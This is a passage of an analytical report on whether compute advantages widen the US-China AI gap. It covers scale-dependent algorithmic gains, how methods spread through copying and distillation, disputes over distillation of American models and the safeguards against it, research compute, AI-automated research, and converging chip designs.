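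The studies disagree most about mixture-of-experts. The MIT team assumes a constant saving of 2x, while the Chicago team estimates 7x to 11x and thinks it grows with scale. Forethought cites two other papers that also find a growing advantage but disagree on its size, with one estimating 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. If the MIT team had counted its 2x as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share of its total would have risen from 88% to about 97%.

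No one has published a controlled comparison at the scale of the largest current models. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, shows that a Chinese developer can already train at a scale where mixture-of-experts helps. If that advantage grows with scale, an American developer with a larger budget would still benefit more, but academics and countries with only small clusters would fall furthest behind.

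### Newer optimisers

Recent work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, supports the view that many algorithmic improvements give the same gain at any scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that Muon and SOAP, two newer alternatives to AdamW, were both about 1.4x more efficient than AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain stayed constant only when the researchers adjusted the training settings properly for each model size.

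Poor settings can create a false impression of scale dependence or make a method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) examined claims that Muon is twice as efficient as AdamW. In one case, the developers had trained the AdamW models with an unusually low learning rate, which made Muon look better. The paper also measured an efficiency gain of 1.2x to 1.3x for SOAP, compared with the 1.4x claimed by SOAP's inventors.

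*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the SOAP and Muon optimisers consistently beat AdamW even in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. They also remained stable when each update used up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. Large updates let a developer spread a run over more chips, so this benefit goes mainly to developers with very large clusters, even if the saving in operations is the same for everyone.

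*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon's advantage in loss shrank as models grew, which seems to suggest that Muon helps less at larger scale. That doesn't necessarily mean it saved less compute, because where returns to compute diminish, a constant 1.4x saving produces a smaller and smaller difference in loss. The paper also found that models trained with Muon forgot more during later fine-tuning on mathematics, and that in larger models AdamW overtook Muon after less pretraining. A saving measured at the end of pretraining may therefore partly disappear during fine-tuning.

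### Better data

Neither the MIT nor the Chicago team ran experiments on data quality, which may have contributed more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

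The two gains overlap, as the component changes did in the MIT study. Multiplying them would give 44x, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by only about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year. Patel and Han say their runs were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains. They also stress that much model research makes large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring compute saved in small runs misses this benefit, which goes mostly to developers who can afford large runs.

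Data filtering may do the opposite. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, whereas a large model can absorb worse text and still benefit from the extra quantity. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If efficiency were proportional to compute to the power −0.1, a 16-fold gap in compute would shrink to about a 12-fold gap in effective compute.

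That might not apply to every improvement in data. Patel and Han tested different selections of existing web text, not text written by experts or generated by other models. Developers now spend heavily on both, and nobody has published curves showing how the value of either changes with scale.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Both studies also leave out the training that turned language models into reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. It also cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, as would be expected if their benefits depended on scale.

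A plausible reason for this pattern is that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to strengthen in a model that rarely succeeds. Forethought reports that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It thinks the method probably depends strongly on scale, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. A clean test would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, and because its main value may lie in tasks unlike those used in training, for which there is no agreed measure.

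If an algorithmic improvement only needs a sufficiently capable starting model, a follower's disadvantage largely disappears once it has one. If the benefit keeps growing with compute, the leader gains more from every such improvement. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and with less training compute, so by early 2025 at least one Chinese developer could already reach any minimum scale that reasoning training requires.

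## Whether improvements spread to rivals through shared architectures, copying and distillation

The 13-month lag calculated for a 16-fold compute gap assumes that both countries use the same algorithms at the same time. In practice, a follower learns of most new methods months after the leader starts using them, and never learns of some. It can still benefit from a method it doesn't know, by training on text generated by the leader's model.

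### Why methods travel

The leading American and Chinese models are Transformers, and many have mixture-of-experts layers. A Transformer stacks attention layers, which relate each word to the words around it, and feed-forward layers, which then process each word separately. Mixture-of-experts designs divide up only the feed-forward layers. Because developers in both countries use the same parts, a developer that reads about a better attention method can add it to its own model without changing the rest. Training methods spread even more easily, since most work with any large Transformer.

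Other developers adopted the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1 after DeepSeek published it in February 2024, almost a year before R1. The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Mistral adapted it for Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025, and reduced the compute it needed by leaving out a reference copy of the model that DeepSeek had used to stop training from drifting too far. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, based the reinforcement learning for its open model Olmo 3 on GRPO. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may use it too, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to know.

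The idea of a reasoning model had spread the other way, from OpenAI to DeepSeek. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Both delays were probably longer, because OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before it announced one.

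Developers can sometimes reproduce most of an advance knowing only that it is possible and roughly how it works. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a test of predicted protein structures, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

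### What a delay costs

Followers are slower because developers keep some methods unpublished and rarely share the data that makes those methods work, such as text written by experts or practice environments for reinforcement learning. Even a published method can fail if a follower's engineers haven't learned to run it reliably on thousands of chips. Followers therefore have to experiment before they can copy a method, and the final training run then takes perhaps three more months. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

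The lag formula can include this delay. Let a be the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and d the number of years by which the follower's algorithms trail the leader's. The follower's methods are then less efficient by a factor of a^d, which raises the effective ratio from R to R × a^d. Putting this into L = ln R / ln g gives

L = (ln R + d ln a) / ln g

With R = 16, a = 3, effective compute growing 12x a year and a delay of six months, the lag is (2.77 + 0.55) / 2.48 = 1.34 years, or about 16 months, compared with 13 months with no delay.

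| Delay in receiving algorithms | Lag if algorithms improve 3x a year | Lag if algorithms improve 9x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 19 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, a six-month delay in obtaining them adds less than three months to the follower's lag, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. The lag is a weighted average of the delay and the 24 months the follower needs to increase its compute 16-fold at 4x a year. The delay gets 44% of the weight when algorithms improve 3x a year and 61% when they improve 9x, so secrecy adds more to the lag when algorithms improve faster.

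By the same arithmetic, secrecy would keep this follower more than 24 months behind only if the leader's methods stayed secret for more than two years on average. Reasoning models took four months to spread, which corresponds to a lag of about 15 months.

The formula applies the same delay to every method. If some methods never reach the follower, it will remain less efficient, however quickly it copies the rest.

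### How much developers keep to themselves

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is the most direct attempt to measure such lasting differences. Three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

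Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

The gain on this scale from ten times the compute, β, is estimated at 0.789. Dividing any other effect by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute it is worth. The effect for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.692 higher than for the first (October 2022 to September 2023), which is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5x.

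The shared gain comes to about 3.5x a year over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of those periods, close to the standard estimate of 3x. But the gain had already reached 7.8x in the period in between, so the regression finds no shared progress after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain is only about 2.2x and isn't statistically significant. This may be because much of the shared progress came from small developers adopting methods that the large ones already had.

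The table converts the developer effects in the same way. The comparison group is small developers, which count as 1x.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61x |
| Microsoft | United States | 60x |
| 01.AI | China | 23x |
| xAI | United States | 13x |
| OpenAI | United States | 10x |
| Anthropic | United States | 9x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7x |
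| Google | United States | 6x |
| Meta | United States | 5x |
| DeepSeek | China | 2x |

The 61x difference is thus between Nvidia and a group of small developers, not between two rivals at the frontier. The table shows no clear national advantage. DeepSeek, the usual example of Chinese efficiency, comes last, and its estimate isn't statistically different from 1x. OpenAI's estimate is even less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.2x to 550x.

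Nvidia and Microsoft also had help from other models. Nvidia made its small Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and using the original to teach the smaller versions, and Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models. The study's compute figures cover only the small model's own training, so a company that distils looks extremely efficient. The researchers list teacher models among the possible ingredients of the secret sauce, so some of what they measure is distillation.

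Differences within a company are nearly as large. After the researchers accounted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A company that can train an efficient model evidently doesn't always do so, perhaps because it designs some models for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test.

At the frontier, secret methods seem to matter much less. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 on the equation's scale. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. The researchers estimate that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance.

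That share depends on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, over 1,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI has never published the figure. If the guess is too high, the regression overstates compute's contribution and makes GPT-4.5 look inefficient, which might explain part of the −1.3. The researchers repeated the analysis without models whose size they knew only from such guesses, and compute remained the largest factor in frontier progress.

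The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. By the same reasoning, a follower that learned all the leader's methods would still fall behind at the frontier if it couldn't get the chips. Secrecy makes more difference to smaller, cheaper models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and proprietary methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared ones. They infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

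However, the regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so it can't distinguish a company that had one secret for two years from one that had a series of secrets that each lasted a few months. It therefore doesn't provide a value for d. It also leaves out reasoning models, the clearest recent case of a method that spread quickly.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

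A rival that can't learn a developer's methods may still be able to learn from the outputs of the developer's models. In distillation as researchers first defined it, a student model learns from all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the next word. From a web page that says "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a student learns only that "Canberra" came after "is". A teacher might assign 93% to Canberra, 4% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne, and the student learns from all three numbers.

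Companies that use a rival's model over the internet usually see only the text it outputs, so most of what people now call distillation is ordinary training on a stronger model's answers. This still saves a lot of work, because a model that learns to reason by trial and error has to produce many failed solutions, while a model trained on those answers can start with worked examples that succeed.

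DeepSeek used R1 to help create 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, and then distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on those examples. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
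| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model on these examples took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the estimate for R1. But Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Distillation replaced the compute-intensive reasoning training but did not reduce the compute needed for the base model. Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, and that chip controls therefore also limit distillation.

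### How much compute distillation saves

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distilled Qwen models need several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH scores. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others. The smallest Qwen model solves 84% of MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

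The evidence is thinner for a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, suggest a similar saving. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters than the larger models, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

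Epoch AI bases its guess of a severalfold saving on these cases, which measure tokens and parameters instead of compute. None of them involves a company distilling a rival's model. If the saving is threefold, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and six-month-old algorithms would be about 11 months behind instead of 16.

The leader can limit how much distillation helps rivals by restricting its best models to selected customers or keeping them for itself. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which training on another model's answers can't fully replace. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 in 2024, warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

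Distillation is more useful to an organisation that needs one particular skill. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a Chinese military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to analyse code inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was far from the frontier by the time the researchers published their paper in 2025, so the size of the American lead hardly matters for a task like this.

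### Accusations and denials

American companies say Chinese developers distil their models on an industrial scale and without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

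Anthropic attributed at least 10 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens in each, which gives 100 billion tokens. That would be plenty of data, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. But only Anthropic can see its records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted this, because the two models came out so close together that Fable could hardly have been the main source of K3's abilities. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's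 technical innovations. Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own innovations. The Chinese government accused the United States of "hegemonism" and said that American companies did similar things.

Some evidence supports that last claim. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes K2.5's parameters, so this differs from collecting a closed model's answers against its owner's terms, but it does show that developers in both countries learn from each other's models.

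Distillation itself is legal and common, and Chinese developers describe it openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for small Qwen models. In its policies, the Chinese government encourages distillation for industrial uses but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

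There is thus much less doubt about whether Chinese developers distil American models than about how much they gain from it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving fits the second account better, since such a saving would make up for only part of a tenfold compute gap.

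### Tighter defences in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to use an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about suspected distillation of their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The US government has been slower to act. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October 2026 the government had neither put Chinese model developers on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it.

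On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards let distillers extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company concentrates on protecting the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic says its filter blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

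Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the reduction, and even a large one might leave distillers with enough data to be useful. If a company had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a cut of 90% to 99% would leave it with 1 billion to 10 billion. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into Qwen. This comparison is rough because Anthropic counts only reasoning tokens, across all distillers, while the 100 billion is an estimate of everything one company may have gathered.

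Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag behind the frontier could grow from a range of three to six months to as much as nine months. That increase of three to six months is about what the formula predicts if followers lose a threefold saving from distillation. But the article gives no source for the nine-month figure. The United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show how much distillation had helped.

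## Whether more compute produces faster efficiency gains

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new method works, so a country with more chips can test more ideas and test them at larger scale. If its algorithms improve faster as a result, the gap can grow even if both countries add chips at the same pace.

### What developers spend on experiments

Most of the compute used to develop a model is not spent on its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

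| Company | R&D compute spending in a year | Share for final training runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as each Chinese company on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. Comparisons of final runs may therefore understate the gap in research. "Everything else" also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so it is an upper limit on spending on experiments. The OpenAI figures are for 2024, while the others run into 2025, when OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on track to reach about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

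The shares are rough. Denain and Wu estimated the operations in each final run and converted them to dollars using assumed rental prices and chip utilisation. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without it, the share falls to about 12%.

A follower that copies proven methods should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Zhipu doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

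Serving customers takes chips away from research. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a forum in Beijing that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research. At Alibaba, he said, "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*. He also guessed that American compute exceeded China's by one to two orders of magnitude, according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Most of that range is well above published estimates of the national gap, but his point about allocation would still apply if the gap were smaller. If the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and uses half of it for research, while the follower can spare only a fifth of its own, the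 leader has 40 times as much compute for research.

### A model of research speed

Let E be experiment compute and v the speed at which a country's researchers improve their algorithms. A simple model is

v = c × E^ε

Here c stands for everything else that affects research, such as talent, and ε is an exponent between 0 and 1. Extra compute makes no difference if ε is 0, while doubling compute doubles the speed of progress if ε is 1. If ε is 0.3, for illustration, 16 times the compute gives 16^0.3, or about 2.3, times the speed. If the leader's algorithms then improve 3x a year, a follower working alone with a sixteenth of the compute would improve its algorithms about 1.6x a year.

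The power on compute is very uncertain, and most published values are assumptions or guesses based on budgets. In a standard economic model, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending, which leaves a power of about 0.3 for everything else, including compute. But those data cover research in general, and most laboratories need far fewer chips than AI developers do. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which by the same reasoning would give a power of 6/7, or about 0.86. That is too high if the spending on compute includes the cost of serving customers.

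| Basis for the power | Power | Speed from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research in general | 0.3 | 2.3x |
| Assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | 0.5 | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute and labour | 0.86 | 11x |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It defends this assumption as plausible and convenient rather than measured. Past data can't easily settle the question, because larger training runs may account for much of the measured progress, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues.

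Even a high power wouldn't make the lag grow forever. The same forecasting paper uses a model from the economist Charles Jones in which each discovery can make the next one harder. The leader reaches the hard problems first, while the follower still has easier ones to solve. If both countries' compute grows 4x a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had two years earlier. If it worked entirely alone, it would eventually repeat the leader's discoveries two years late. Its algorithms would then be a ninth as efficient, because efficiency growing 3x a year gains a factor of nine in two years. The lag would rise from 13 months and settle at 24, and the power would affect only how soon it got there.

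Copying stops it earlier, at about 16 months if new methods take six months to spread. Faster discovery therefore matters most when developers can keep their methods secret for a long time.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A country short of chips might hire more researchers instead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well that works by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

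The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee. A value above 1 means substitution is fairly easy. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

The estimate of σ depended on the measure of compute. When the measure was all research compute, σ was 2.58, so researchers and chips looked like good substitutes. When it was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as chips became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly.

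Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the research compute in them is a guess. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. Later figures from Denain and Wu give reason to doubt that the one-third ratio holds for every company. For each dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about nine on other R&D compute, Zhipu seven and MiniMax three.

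Much of the disagreement is over whether small experiments predict the results of large training runs. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is reliable, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Lin said, according to ChinaTalk, that Alibaba's researchers tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because they couldn't afford to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. If the amount of training text shrinks in proportion to the model, the smaller test takes about a fifteenth of the compute. But developers who rely on small tests may miss methods whose advantage appears only at larger scale.

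Needing near-frontier experiments is less of a handicap for a follower than it sounds. In the second version of the model, the important quantity is research compute relative to the company's own training runs. By that measure Zhipu was close to OpenAI, because its final runs were much smaller. A shortage of experiments would hold Zhipu back mainly when it tried to develop models as large as OpenAI's.

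### Whether scarcity makes research bolder

The opposing argument is that developers with few chips make better use of them, partly because they lose less when an idea fails. In the model, scarcity would raise c while lowering E. To keep pace with a leader that has 16 times the compute, the follower would need a c 2.3 times the leader's if the power is 0.3, which seems possible. If the power is 0.86, it would need a c 11 times the leader's.

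Lin made a version of this argument, saying that developers with plenty of GPUs seem to waste some of them and have little incentive to redesign their algorithms and computing systems together. Moonshot AI is another example besides DeepSeek. It trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with Muon, then still a new optimiser, and had to find a fix when training became unstable. Moonshot says Muon doubled what the model learned from each token, a bigger gain than other researchers found in smaller models.

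Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described almost the opposite tendency at the same event. He said Chinese teams can often improve on an idea with very few GPUs once someone has shown that it works. But he thought too few people in China would take on problems that might have no solution, such as getting models to keep learning after training. Yao blamed the business environment and culture as well as the economy, so more chips alone might not change this.

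The two accounts are compatible if scarcity encourages more efficient versions of known ideas more than it encourages new ideas. That would help a follower catch up more than it would help it take the lead. Business Standard reported that Lin also thought Chinese companies were unlikely to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years.

### AI systems that do research

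When people do the research, a country's chips only run the experiments. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a country with more compute can have more of them. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the compute gap stays the same. It judged the gains from using AI this way to be noticeable but not game-changing as of April 2026, and expected that to change within a few years.

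Automation matters so much in the model because it makes research depend more on compute. With a power of 0.3 for experiments and 0.7 for research labour, automating a share of the labour with AI systems moves that share of the 0.7 to compute. The table uses these powers and assumes a 16-fold compute gap, with equally many human researchers and equally good AI researchers in both countries.

| Share of research labour done by AI | Power of compute | Leader's research speed relative to the follower's |
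|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 2.3x |
| A quarter | 0.48 | 3.7x |
| Half | 0.65 | 6.1x |
| All | 1.00 | 16x |

The last row is probably too high, since thousands of AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work. But the leader would probably have better AI researchers as well as more of them.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development, which is unsurprising if people still have to do the rest. If research steps happen one after another and AI completes 26% of the work instantly, the whole process still takes 74% as long, a speedup of only about 1.35x.

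Individual discoveries have also been modest. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut language model training time by 1%. A saving of that size won't do much to speed up the search for further improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. In the model, progress keeps accelerating without more training compute or human researchers only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to 2.4x, and a gain of 15% compounds to 4x.

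Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see ample evidence that the return has been rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. It reports mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration. If research requires labor and experiments in fixed proportion, millions of additional AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

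The follower can fall further behind even if the 15% threshold is never reached. The threshold determines whether progress can keep accelerating by itself, but well before that point a leader can gain more from AI researchers than its rival does, because it has the compute to run more of them.

Chinese developers are automating research too. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max spent more than a month building training data, designing experiments and looking for faults with almost no human involvement. Over 33 rounds, it raised its score on Artificial Analysis's tests from 40 to 45, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Alibaba also says the model adapted its own software to a new chip from Alibaba's design unit and nearly doubled the amount of text each running copy could process. Such work could be especially valuable in a country that has to switch to unfamiliar domestic chips. These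 are company claims, and Liu Dayiheng, the new head of Qwen, described the work as preliminary.

### How to recognise a gap that feeds on itself

A growing lag between the leading country and a follower wouldn't be enough to show that more compute produces faster efficiency gains, because the leader might have bought more chips or stopped rivals from distilling its models. The effect could also exist with a steady lag, because if progress accelerates, a follower can stay two years behind while the difference between the two countries' models grows every year.

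A better test would compare algorithms at the same amount of training compute, so that larger runs can't explain the difference. If the leader's methods pulled further ahead each year while the ratio of physical compute stayed roughly constant, and neither distillation nor slower copying explained the widening gap, compute would probably be producing the efficiency advantage. Researchers could also check whether discoveries speed up when a developer's budget jumps. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its experiment compute also triples, its research should speed up by about 1.4x assuming a power of 0.3, or 2.6x assuming a power of 0.86, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

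Evidence that using AI in research leads to further AI improvement would have to come from several generations of models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number like the one used for infectious diseases. If a 10% improvement in one model helps its developer find an extra 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after that, the number is 0.5 and the effect dies out. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. According to the paper, the number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid when it is below 1.

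For more compute to give the leading country an efficiency advantage, it would have to make that country's algorithms improve faster, and the follower would have to be unable to use the resulting improvements. Outsiders can't yet calculate the rate of improvement for even one company. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

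## Whether converging chip designs give every country the same hardware gains

Better chips give developers more operations per dollar, and Pilz and colleagues assume that all developers gain equally. This assumption is plausible for countries that can buy the best chips. But the United States bans the sale of those chips to China, so Chinese developers increasingly depend on chips that Chinese companies design and make. These chips have come to resemble Nvidia's closely, but they are several times slower, and Chinese factories make far fewer of them.

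### What AI chips have in common

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Much of the silicon in AI chips is therefore used for units that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores and Huawei calls Cube units. These units sit on logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Factories can't make a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put two or more side by side in one package.

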